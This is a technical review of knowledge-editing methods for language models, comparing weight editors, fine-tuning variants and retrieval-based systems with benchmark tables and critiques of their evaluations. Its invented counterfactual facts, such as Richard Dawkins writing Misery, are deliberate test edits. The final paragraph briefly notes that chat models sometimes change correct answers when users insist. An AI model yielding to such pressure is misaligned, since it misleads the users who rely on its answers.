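An example in the MEND paper shows a weakness in the second loss. After an edit changed a small model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model also named the same man as vice president. MEND draws its unrelated questions at random, so training rarely penalises damage to the answers for closely related questions.

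### Why MEND generalises only as far as its training

L_e rewards the editor only for generalising to the paraphrases in its training set. For zsRE, Mitchell and colleagues used back-translated questions, the mild paraphrases that Yao and colleagues criticised. Training on these does not reward the editor for finding a weight change that also works for "Readers know ____ as the author of Misery", let alone one that makes the model infer that the author of *Misery* is a biologist.

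*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) keeps MEND's basic design but replaces the paraphrases in L_e with questions whose answers follow from the new fact. For the invented fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, one question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. *PropMEND* also computes the gradient over the whole statement and edits lower layers. When Liu, Durrett and Choi put paraphrases back into L_e and changed nothing else, accuracy on such questions fell from 56.7 to 10.6 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for the unedited model.

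Training on consequences extends the limit but does not remove it. The table gives accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, grouped by whether the real-world entities and relations appeared in the editor's training data. The larger editor has 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million and was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000.

| Method | Both seen | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
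| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Standard MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

The larger editor is almost perfect on familiar material but no better when both parts are new. Putting the fact in the prompt gives far more even results, because it relies on the model's general ability to use information in its context. These tests measure inference on a small model, so they are only indirect evidence for the point about harder paraphrases.

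Later editors differ from MEND mostly in how they are trained. According to *EMSEdit* (2025), MALMEN separates the calculations for the model and the editor to save memory, and RLEdit also trains on the losses from several previous edits so that the editor learns to work on a model it has already changed. *HiEdit* (2026) still feeds its editor the same two vectors, u and δ.

### FT-L, FT-M and LoRA

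Fine-tuning needs no trained editor, but whoever runs it must choose which weights to train, which tokens to include in the loss, and when to stop.

| Variant | Weights that change | Tokens in the loss | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | Feed-forward weights in selected layers | Answer tokens, all predicted from the end of the prompt | Few steps; in some versions, a cap on how far each weight can move |
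| FT-M | The same | Answer tokens, each predicted from the text before it | Few steps |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the frozen weights, often in every layer | Answer only or whole text, as the user chooses | Rank of the added matrices |

The choice of loss matters most for FT-L and FT-M. In EasyEdit, a widely used library for model editing, FT-L trains the model to predict "Richard", "Daw" and "kins" at the same position, right after "The author of Misery is". The three tokens therefore compete, and the model is never trained to predict "Daw" after "Richard". FT-M uses the normal next-token loss, computed only on the answer.

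*In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied FT-L and FT-M to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-2-7B-chat, for at most 25 steps per edit. On recent facts from Wikidata, FT-L succeeded on 45.6 percent of exact wordings and FT-M on 100 percent. FT-M scored 59.3 percent on portability, compared with 36.6 percent for ROME. Some of fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editor therefore probably comes from weak versions of it.

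LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits the rank of the change but not its size, and a LoRA edit can still affect unrelated answers. After training, the product can be merged into W, so the edited model needs no extra computation to run.

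### Learning a string instead of a fact

If an editor fine-tunes a model on "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins", the loss is close to zero as soon as the model completes that sentence with Dawkins's name. The loss has no term for "Who wrote Misery?" or for a request to list Dawkins's books, so any weight change that produces the right completion is good enough. That change affects another question only to the extent that the question and the training sentence produce overlapping inputs to the changed weights.

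In the PropMEND experiments, Liu and colleagues separated questions whose answers appear word for word in the edited sentence from questions whose answers do not. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on each sentence raised accuracy on the first group from 11.6 to 76.0 percent but lowered it on the second from 9.2 to 7.8 percent. Standard MEND showed the same pattern, with 64.5 percent on the first group and 8.2 percent on the second.

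Every score is low because many questions in the second group concern obscure people, and such a small model knows little about them. Yet the same model reached 22.4 percent when the sentence was in its prompt, so it could evidently draw some inferences from the fact that fine-tuning did not enable it to draw. One response is to fine-tune on many synthetic documents that mention or imply the fact in different settings, so that learning a single string is not enough to reduce the loss.

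### Facts late in a passage

Real updates often come as paragraphs, which fine-tuning can use directly, without first converting them into triples. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a fact's position in the paragraph affects how well the edited model answers questions about it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages from the AKEW dataset, either by changing one feed-forward module or by adding LoRA matrices to every layer, and asked about the facts in the order in which they appeared. Answers about the seventh fact or later matched the reference much less well than answers about the first, with drops of up to 56.0 percent on ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, and up to 38.3 percent on a measure of similar meaning.

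Zhou and colleagues propose that the model learns each fact together with the text before it. When it learns the last sentence of a passage on *Misery*, the rest of the passage is in its context, but a user later asks the question without that text. To test this, they put the earlier text before the question, after checking that it did not contain the answer. This raised the probability of the right answer almost to its level for facts early in the passage.

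Some of this may come from ambiguous prompts rather than from a fault in how the weights store the fact. For a passage about the actress Blanchette Brunoy, one test prompt reads "Brunoy began her acting career in". The passage gives the 1930s, but the fine-tuned models answered the 1990s. Brunoy is also a town near Paris, and on another prompt about "Brunoy" one editor made the model mention a historic clock tower. Restoring the passage makes it clear which Brunoy the prompt is about, which would help even a model that had stored the fact perfectly. Giving the same text to an unedited model would help separate the two effects.

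Zhou and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified model. In training, the model attends to a relevant token (such as "Misery") and a context token from earlier in the passage. One gradient step ties the new answer to the mixture of both. If the two tokens receive equal attention and the step size is 0.8, the new answer scores 0.80 and the original 0.50 when both tokens are present. Without the context token, the new answer falls to 0.57 and the original rises to 0.71, so the model reverts to the original answer.

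The proof depends on a step size below 1 in these units. With a larger step, the model would give the new answer in both cases. The proof therefore shows how gradient training can produce context reliance, but it does not establish the paper's claim that the effect is inherent in such training. The experiments give that claim some support, since training for 30 steps instead of 10 did not remove the decline, and larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, showed a steeper one.

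Two simple fixes failed. Training on each sentence separately slightly improved accuracy on later facts but lowered it on early ones, probably because a sentence beginning with "He" no longer showed whom it was about. Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered accuracy at every position. All the paraphrases kept the same content around each fact, which may be why they did not weaken the link between the fact and that content.

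### COIN: the same prediction from less text

COIN (Context-Independent editing) adds two terms to the usual next-token loss. The first penalises the KL divergence between the model's prediction from all the preceding text and its prediction from only the last few tokens (5 for chat models, 10 for base models). This trains the model to predict the next word of a fact from the words closest to it. The second penalises weight changes in directions that Wikipedia text uses heavily, based on the same kind of matrix as C in ROME.

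ROUGE fell by 22.9 percent from the first fact to the last with COIN, compared with 41.8 percent with plain fine-tuning. The next table gives average ROUGE scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for two forms of the AKEW test and for the UnKEBench dataset.

| Method | AKEW, sentence completion | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit on separate triples | 34.7 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
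| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.0 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 23.6 percent is relative, with the UnKEBench score rising from 36.0 to 44.5. Most of the benefit on sentence completion comes from the first added term, and the second alone left the score at 51.8. The remaining decline may come from the fixed five-token window, which often leaves out the name a pronoun refers to.

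Plain fine-tuning also beat AlphaEdit here, even though Zhou and colleagues gave AlphaEdit triples built directly from the test questions, so it didn't have to extract them. On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that need several steps of reasoning, fine-tuning scored 71.7 percent and AlphaEdit 40.2 percent when the new answer only had to be more likely than the original. Fine-tuning scored 5.6 percent when the model had to produce the new answer exactly, so it had moved the model away from the original answer in most cases without reliably getting it to the new one.

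### Do editors learn shortcuts?

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* argues that editing resembles an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective does not require the change to involve the meaning of the sentence. The paper tests this on nine closed-form and related editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not MEND or fine-tuning, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

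Each edit and each question comes in a positive and a negated form. For the actress Danielle Darrieux, the edit is either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not". The question is the sentence cut off after "is" or "is not". If only one of the two is negated, "English" is the wrong continuation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which MEMIT made Llama-3-8B-Instruct produce it.

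| Dataset | Edit "is", question "is" | Edit "is", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is not" | Edit "is not", question "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The editors did badly in the first three rows. The last row does not fit the paper's statement that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets. On WikiCounterfact, positive edits led to the wrong continuation of a negated sentence in only 4 to 8 percent of cases across the nine editors.

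The paper also gives no scores for unedited models on negated sentences. If a model already tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it handled negation poorly before the edit, and the edit only changed which word it wrongly predicts.

For closed-form editors, the position of the edit is a more specific explanation than a hidden adversarial shortcut. These editors write the new value at the subject's last token, whose key does not depend on the words that follow. An edit made with "is not English" therefore uses the same key as one made with "is English", and in both cases the search for the value raises the probability of "English". Later layers still process the word "not", but the edit does nothing to make them use it. Fine-tuning and MEND also change the weights at the positions of later words, including "not", so the figures may not apply to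 them. Their usual losses have the same gap, though, since they include no questions for which a negation makes the new answer wrong.

In a second test, the edited model must judge whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. MEMIT's edits to Llama 3 succeeded on 98.2 percent of the usual CounterFact prompts, but the model judged only 64.6 percent of the new statements true. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 93.4 and 37.3 percent. The long instruction before the statement changes the key for the subject, which may explain some of the drop.

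This test also provides some evidence against the paper's strongest claim. Its scoring leaves out statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit, so every success is a label that changed from false to true. Learning only to write "English" after the name would not obviously change that label. Together, the tests show that these editors connect a subject to an answer but make too little use of the words between them, which is a serious defect but does not show that every edit is meaningless.

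### Training the model to match its own answers in context

Two methods try to give fine-tuning a better target than a single string. Consistent In-Context Editing, despite its name, is a weight editor, and it uses added context only during training. Qi and colleagues start from the observation that a model often uses a fact sensibly when it is in the prompt. They have GPT-4 write a statement of the new fact, c, and compare the model's output for a question q with and without c in front. The loss is

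L = L_FT + λ KL(p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q)).

L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new answer. The second term moves the model's output without the statement c closer to its output with c. At each step, the model samples a continuation after seeing c, the question and the answer "Richard Dawkins", then trains on the answer and continuation with c removed. The target changes as the model improves, but it stays fixed within each step so that training does not make the model ignore c.

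Qi and colleagues prove that if a model samples its own continuations without the added statement c and trains on them, the objective reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. Removing c from their method lowered portability on zsRE from 55.5 to 46.0 percent.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, Consistent In-Context Editing scored only 1 to 2 points higher than FT-M on portability in the three datasets that measure it. Locality was 3 to 5 points higher on those datasets, and rose from 35.3 to 70.6 percent on a fourth, WikiBio. The text after the answer was also more natural. On recent Wikidata facts, the team's measure of how improbable that text is under the original model fell from 70.6 to 34.1.

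The added context does not explain the better locality, however. A version that sampled from the original model without any added statement scored 65.6 percent on zsRE locality, against 57.0 for the full method, and lost less than 2 points of portability. The naturalness result is also highly sensitive to λ. On zsRE, the naturalness measure was 15.5 with λ at 1.0, but 281 at 0.8 and 324 at 1.2. The method's clearest benefit over good fine-tuning is that it causes less unintended damage. It is only slightly better at carrying the fact over to other questions.

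### EtCon: consolidating an edit after making it

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, address a different mismatch, between fine-tuning and use. Fine-tuning uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, but in use the model has to continue from its own output. EtCon (edit, then consolidate) therefore adds a second training stage in which the model generates its own answers.

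The first stage fine-tunes selected feed-forward layers. The model writes out its reasoning for the question, and the editor filters out reasoning that does not fit, then replaces the final answer with the new one. A clipping rule stops training from raising a token's probability further once it reaches 1.6 times its value before the current edit.

The second stage uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and a reward function scores them for accuracy, format, brevity and consistency. Training favours answers that score above the group's average. If one of four answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the good answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all four are wrong and get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from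 them.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits one after another to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

| Method | Exact wording | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8 | 2.4 | 38.6 |
| Consolidation only | 5.2 | 4.7 | 38.4 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| FT-M, then consolidation | 62.9 | 52.7 | 24.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 14.0 | 6.3 |
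| AlphaEdit, then consolidation | 50.4 | 38.7 | 5.4 |
| EtCon, both stages | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 |

Consolidation improves results on paraphrases far more than Consistent In-Context Editing does, although the two teams used different models and tests. It also lowers FT-M's locality by a further 4.4 points, and it cannot repair a model that editing has already broken. After AlphaEdit had reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score to zero on another dataset, QAEdit, the score was still zero after consolidation.

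Li and colleagues conclude that the first stage stores the fact and the second makes the model use it. They cite the poor result of consolidation alone as evidence that an edit must come first. A simpler explanation is that an unedited model almost never answers "Richard Dawkins", so GRPO rarely has a correct answer to reward. A small edit could make that answer just common enough to appear in the samples, and reinforcement learning could then do most of the editing. The CounterFact results fit this explanation, since EtCon's first stage alone reached only 3.3 percent on the exact wording and both stages together reached 67.1 percent.

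Without the reward for consistency, accuracy fell from 67.1 to 51.6 percent, and the model often gave the new answer and then immediately reverted to the original. Without the reward for brevity, success on paraphrases fell from 53.4 to 22.4 percent, and some answers contained both the original and the new fact. Fine-tuning on the answer alone cannot penalise either failure, because it never trains on what the model writes after the answer.

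Even after consolidation, models struggle to reason from the new fact. On two-step MQuAKE questions, the model edited with EtCon answered 24.2 percent correctly, compared with 2.7 percent for the model edited with FT-M. Before editing, the model answered 69.1 percent of the same questions correctly under the original facts.

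## IKE, SERAC, GRACE and SCR: editing without changing the weights

IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, SERAC passes it to a second model, GRACE inserts a stored vector into one layer, and SCR looks up the fact as text for the original model to read. None of these methods changes the original model's weights, so an edit cannot permanently damage the model, and deleting it restores the original behaviour. But the system has to work out for every question whether an edit applies.

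### IKE: a prompt made of other edits

IKE (in-context knowledge editing) relies on language models' ability to learn a task from examples. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, fill most of the prompt with demonstrations from other edits. Each demonstration gives a new fact, a question, and the answer that a correctly edited model should give. A COPY demonstration repeats the new fact word for word, an UPDATE demonstration rewords it, and a RETAIN demonstration asks about something outside the edit's scope and gives the original answer.

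For the *Misery* edit, a shortened prompt would contain these lines:

| Type | New fact | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | The author of Dracula is Jane Austen. | The author of Dracula is Jane Austen. |
| UPDATE | The author of Emma is Charles Darwin. | Emma was written by Charles Darwin. |
| RETAIN | The author of Ivanhoe is Isaac Newton. | Rob Roy was written by Walter Scott. |
| The edit itself | The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins. | Who wrote Misery? |

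The model continues the last line. The UPDATE example suggests the answer "Richard Dawkins". If the last question were "Who wrote The Shining?", the RETAIN example would suggest keeping the answer "Stephen King".

A full prompt has 4 COPY, 12 UPDATE and 16 RETAIN demonstrations, for a total of 32. To choose them, IKE turns each record in a pool of other edits into a vector that represents its question, original answer and new answer. It picks the records closest to the current edit and puts the most similar ones last, next to the question.

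In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested IKE on 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, using the lenient comparison between the probabilities of two answers.

| Method | Exact wording | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without COPY | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
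| IKE without UPDATE | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| IKE without RETAIN | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |

Adding a single sentence was enough to make the model prefer the new answer for most paraphrases, but the model also applied that answer to neighbouring subjects. The demonstrations mainly taught it which questions the edit should not affect, though they could also make it apply the edit too narrowly. With only four demonstrations, success on paraphrases was 83.5 percent, lower than with none, probably because the model had learned that some questions fall outside the edit's scope and sometimes treated a paraphrase as one of them.

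The choice of demonstrations mostly affected the neighbour score, which fell from 77.0 to 45.0 percent when Zheng and colleagues picked demonstrations at random. The paraphrase score hardly changed. Larger models scored higher with the same prompt, and the 175-billion-parameter OPT model reached 98.8 percent on paraphrases and 85.1 percent on neighbours.

### Why rewarding success removes the protection for neighbours

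IKE uses the same mixture of demonstrations for every edit. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced DR-IKE, which instead uses reinforcement learning to train a small retriever that ranks demonstrations by how much they help the edit, and drops the least useful ones. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that this training removes RETAIN demonstrations and proposed MO-IKE to fix this.

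DR-IKE removes RETAIN demonstrations because its reward reflects how they weaken the edit but not how they help preserve neighbouring facts. A RETAIN demonstration shows the model a new fact and then an answer that ignores it, which makes the model somewhat more likely to give the original answer to the edited question too.

Suppose a prompt with RETAIN demonstrations produces the new answer 80 percent of the time and preserves 60 percent of neighbouring facts. Without the demonstrations, the figures are 95 and 20 percent. A reward for edit success alone averages 0.80 with the demonstrations and 0.95 without them, so the retriever learns to leave them out. MO-IKE subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a neighbouring fact changes. The average is then 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 with the demonstrations and 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 without them, so the retriever learns to keep them. MO-IKE also subtracts 1 for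 a failed paraphrase, which this example ignores.

MO-IKE builds the prompt one demonstration at a time. At each step, the retriever either adds a COPY, UPDATE or RETAIN example or stops. Training compares eight prompts for the same edit using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that EtCon also uses, but adjusts only the retriever. The table gives averages over five training runs on Llama-3.2-3B.

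| Measure | DR-IKE | MO-IKE |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 87.1 | 91.1 |
| Neighbouring facts retained | 41.0 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrase consistency | 79.1 | 77.7 |

MO-IKE therefore greatly improves locality but does not make edits more robust to rewording. In a single-run comparison, DR-IKE retained 34.7 percent of neighbouring facts, MO-IKE trained without either of its new penalties retained 50.0 percent, and the full method retained 57.7 percent, so about two-thirds of the gain came from changes other than the penalties. One change that may be especially important is that MO-IKE can also raise its reward by rearranging the whole prompt, whereas DR-IKE's retriever ranks only RETAIN demonstrations and so has little else to discard.

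An example in the MO-IKE paper suggests how much the order of demonstrations matters. The edit changes the language of the animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French. The IKE and MO-IKE prompts contain the same six demonstrations in different orders. IKE's prompt ends with two RETAIN lines whose answer is "Russian", and the model answers "Russian". MO-IKE's prompt ends with a COPY line whose answer is "French", and the model answers "French". A tendency to repeat the most recent answer would be enough to explain both results. In a separate test in the paper, randomly shuffling the demonstrations gave edit success rates from 77.0 to 91.0 percent. Zheng and colleagues, however, had found that order had almost no effect on GPT-J.

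With the newer Qwen3-4B, plain IKE reached 98.7 percent on the exact wording and 94.7 percent on paraphrases, but it retained only 46.3 percent of neighbouring facts, against 53.0 percent for MO-IKE. A more capable model evidently follows the added fact more reliably, but it still often applies the fact where it isn't relevant.

### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

SERAC gives the decision about scope to a separate network. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, store each edit as text, such as "Who wrote Misery? Richard Dawkins". When a question x arrives, a scope classifier g estimates the probability that x falls within the scope of each stored edit. SERAC takes the edit z with the highest probability and answers as follows:

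answer = h(z, x) if g(z, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise.

Here f is the original model and h is the counterfactual model, a second language model that reads the edit and the question together. In the question-answering tests, h was a small T5 model and f was a large one.

The faster of SERAC's two classifiers turns the edit and the question into separate vectors and computes g = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The threshold of g = 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83. If "Who is the author of Misery?" lies 0.4 from the stored edit, g is 0.85 and SERAC fetches the edit. For a paraphrase at a distance of 1.0, g is 0.37 and the original model answers "Stephen King". The slower classifier reads the edit and the question together. On a set that included harder questions, it raised success from 92.1 to 98.3 percent.

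Mitchell and colleagues train SERAC's classifier on pairs of edits and questions, labelled as in or out of scope, and separately train the counterfactual model to answer the in-scope questions. Like MEND, SERAC therefore depends on how varied its training questions are. However, it does not need retraining for a different original model, and its edits do not overwrite one another. Adding edits one at a time produces the same system as adding them together, and success hardly fell with 75 edits in the store.

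The classifier has more trouble with text that closely resembles an edit but falls outside its scope. On a fact-checking dataset with many claims about quantities, it correctly excluded only 70.6 percent of such claims. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two sentences that differ only in whether the United States had recorded 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths. A single vector for each sentence may not preserve that difference.

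### GRACE: a stored activation with a radius

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, store vectors from inside the model instead of text. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that enters a chosen layer at the last token of the edit's prompt. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE finds the value by 100 steps of gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, so that inserting it makes the model give the new answer.

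For a new question, GRACE finds the key nearest to the question's activation. If the activation lies within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output at the last prompt token with the value stored with that key. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged. A paraphrase therefore gets either the full replacement or none, whereas ROME can apply part of its shift.

Adding an edit can change the radii of existing entries. Suppose the *Misery* entry has a radius of 1, which is also the starting radius for new entries. GRACE then treats a second edit in one of three ways:

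| Second edit | Distance from the *Misery* key | What GRACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 3.0 | Creates a separate entry with radius 1 |
| Same new answer | 1.5 | Enlarges the *Misery* radius to 2 |
| Different new answer | 1.2 | Creates an entry and sets both radii to 0.6 |

A paraphrase of the *Misery* question at a distance of 0.8 works before the second edit, but in the last case it falls outside the reduced radius and the model reverts. A later edit can therefore undo an earlier one for some wordings without changing the earlier edit's stored value. A larger starting radius would cover more paraphrases, but also more unrelated questions.

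Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on a T5 model with 60 million parameters. GRACE used 137 entries for 1,000 zsRE edits and still had an F1 score (overlap with the right answer) of 0.96 on them after the last edit. Related questions evidently had similar activations in that model. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) found that in Llama-2-7B, paraphrases fell outside the usual radius around GRACE's entries, and that widening it from 1 to 15 helped very little.

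The position of the key probably explains much of this. ROME takes its key from the subject, whereas GRACE takes it from the end of the prompt. The model has to produce a name after "The author of Misery is", but it may begin a full sentence after "Who wrote Misery?". The activations at the end of these prompts can therefore differ even though both have the same answer.

GRACE also edits each answer in isolation. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the model's answer for the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not make the model name swine flu as the second-to-last one.

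### SCR: retrieve, confirm, answer

SCR (selective contextual reasoning) combines a text store with the original model's own reading ability, and needs no training. He and colleagues describe three steps:

1. A retriever compares the question with every stored statement and returns the most similar ones.
2. The language model reads these statements and the question, then picks the statement that best matches what the question asks or replies that none is relevant.
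3. If the model picked a statement, it answers with that statement in the prompt as an "updated fact". Otherwise it answers the question alone.

The second step deals with questions about the same subject but a different relation. For example, "When was Misery published?" shares its most distinctive word with the stored sentence about the author. He and colleagues found that the retriever often scored such questions as very similar to stored edits, so a similarity threshold could not reliably exclude them. The model can distinguish the question about a date from the sentence about an author.

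This step may also reject useful facts, because the model is told to return none if the facts cannot answer the question. Answering "Where was the author of Misery born?" requires the edit, but the edit does not contain a birthplace. A model that takes the instruction literally would discard the edit and answer with King's birthplace.

### Not fetched, or fetched and not followed

An edit in an outside store can fail because the system does not fetch it, or because the system fetches it but the answer does not follow it. Let F be the share of in-scope questions for which the system finds the right edit, and let A be the share of those questions that then get the new answer. If the unedited model gives the new answer to a share B of the remaining questions, then

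accuracy = F × A + (1 − F) × B.

For counterfactual edits, B is close to zero because a model rarely credits Richard Dawkins with *Misery* without the edit. Accuracy is then roughly the product of the two rates. For example, a system that retrieves the edit for 90 percent of questions and follows it in 95 percent of those cases is about 85.5 percent accurate (0.90 × 0.95).

Mitchell and colleagues measured both parts of SERAC in 2022. In their harder questions, the model had to give a fact that follows from the edit or judge whether a statement was true or false.

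| Questions | Edit fetched | Right answer from the edit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrases | 98.5 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| Harder questions | 85.5 | 98.7 | 84.4 |

Nearly all the drop in success on harder questions came from the retrieval step. If both kinds of question were equally common, the products would give an overall success rate of 91.2 percent, and the team measured 91.3 percent.

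Mitchell and colleagues found the opposite failure when they kept the same classifier but gave the retrieved edit to the original T5 model instead of the counterfactual model. Success on ordinary questions fell from 98.6 to 48.7 percent. The original T5 had been trained to answer questions from memory, so it often didn't use the edit in its input. Current chat models are trained far more to use text in a prompt, so this result is a poor guide to how often they would fail to use an edit.

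Changing SCR's retriever mainly affects the retrieval step. When He and colleagues replaced the retriever with a less specialised version, accuracy on the exact wording of zsRE edits fell by 5 to 6 points on each of three models.

Published IKE scores do not include this step. Zheng and colleagues always put the right fact in the prompt, so F was 100 percent by construction. They propose adding an external store to handle many edits, but such a system would lose some accuracy whenever its retriever missed the right fact. Comparing IKE's scores directly with those of SERAC or GRACE therefore overstates IKE's relative performance on paraphrases. It also understates IKE's performance on neighbouring questions, because a good retriever would have left the fact out of those prompts.

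Each change to a question tends to cause a different failure:

| Change | Usual failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Not fetched | The question's vector moves away from the stored entry |
| Distractor | Mostly not fetched | The added text changes the vector or matches other entries |
| Conflicting prompt | Fetched but not followed | The objection competes with the new fact |

These are tendencies, and they can change with how a system builds its search query. If a retriever searches with a whole 300-word passage about the plot of *Misery*, the one line about its author may have little influence on the search. Searching with only the final question would avoid that, but not if the question was "Who wrote it?", which doesn't name the book. A conflicting prompt can also cause a fetch failure. "That's wrong, think again" contains nothing that would lead a retriever to *Misery*, and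 under GRACE the activation after such a message is unlikely to lie near one recorded after the original question.

### Side memories that become harder to tell apart

Some weight editors have a fetch step too. WISE copies one of the model's feed-forward matrices, W, and trains only the copy, W′, which it calls a side memory. Each input then goes through either the original matrix or the copy. If a is the input's activation, the routing score is

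‖a(W′ − W)‖,

the size of the difference between the outputs of the two matrices. A score above a threshold sends the input to the copy. During training, WISE pushes scores up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. This becomes harder as edits accumulate, since each edit changes W′ and may raise the score of inputs that have nothing to do with it.

*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots these scores for Llama 3 after 1,550 edits from the WikiBigEdit dataset, and in a second test that corrected about 600 invented statements. With the earlier training loss, the scores of edited, reworded and unrelated questions overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well. With REPAIR's training, the scores formed distinct groups. The plots are direct evidence of a routing problem, but the paper does not report how many questions went to the wrong memory. In earlier work, He and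 colleagues estimated that only about 30 percent of tokens went to the correct memory with WISE on Llama-2.

The accuracy figures help distinguish the failures. For each number of zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the table shows success on the exact wording, then on paraphrases.

| Edits | GRACE | WISE | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 / 36 | 94 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
| 30 | 96 / 17 | 62 / 60 | 93 / 90 |
| 120 | 94 / 14 | 57 / 58 | 76 / 74 |
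| 1,000 | 93 / 8 | 45 / 44 | 68 / 65 |

Nearly all of GRACE's failures are in retrieval. Its stored values still produce the new answer when the exact question is asked, but paraphrases rarely reach them. Shrinking radii could explain the further fall from 36 to 8 percent, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

WISE is harder to interpret because both of its scores fall together. Bad routing would cause this, but so would later edits overwriting earlier ones inside the copy. Wang and colleagues give an example that fits either explanation. After an edit gave 2006 as the launch year of an athletics competition, an earlier editor also answered "2006" when asked for the release date of a television season. The question may have wrongly reached the side memory, or the side memory may have learned to produce that year too readily.

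REPAIR groups similar edits before training on them and makes their internal representations more alike. It also monitors failures, deletes the side memory with the highest error rate, and trains a replacement on the failed edits. In one test on Qwen2.5, grouping similar edits instead of mixing them made the boundaries between memories clearer, raising locality from 29.4 to 42.5 percent, but it lowered success on the exact wording of the edits from 43.5 to 23.1 percent.

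### Why an edit in the prompt survives rewording but yields to contradiction

When the new fact is in the prompt, the model can use its ordinary attention to connect "Misery" in the question with "Misery" in the added sentence, and "wrote" with "author". The question does not have to match a key or vector from an earlier wording, so a competent model should answer "Who wrote Misery?" as easily as it completes "The author of Misery is".

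GPT-J scored 91.0 percent on paraphrases when given only the new fact, which supports this account, but small chat models have done much worse. On Llama-3.2-3B, the MO-IKE team tested FactPrompt, which introduces the new fact with a short narrative. It succeeded on 55.3 percent of exact wordings and only 25.7 percent of paraphrases. IKE reached 68.0 percent on the same paraphrases, so demonstrations of rewording can still help small models.

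Contradiction is different because the objection, like the added fact, is text in the prompt. The prompt then contains both "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" and "That's wrong, the answer is something else", while the model's weights still favour Stephen King. If the objection makes the model rely less on the added fact, its answer can revert to Stephen King.

Suppose, for example, that the weights give King a 4-point logit lead over Dawkins, and the added sentence raises Dawkins's logit by 7 points, so Dawkins leads by 3. If a user's objection halves the sentence's influence to 3.5 points, King leads by 0.5, even though the objection didn't mention King or supply any evidence. A weight edit that shifted the logits by the same 7 points would not depend on a sentence that the user can dispute. It could still fail, because chat models sometimes change their answers when users insist.

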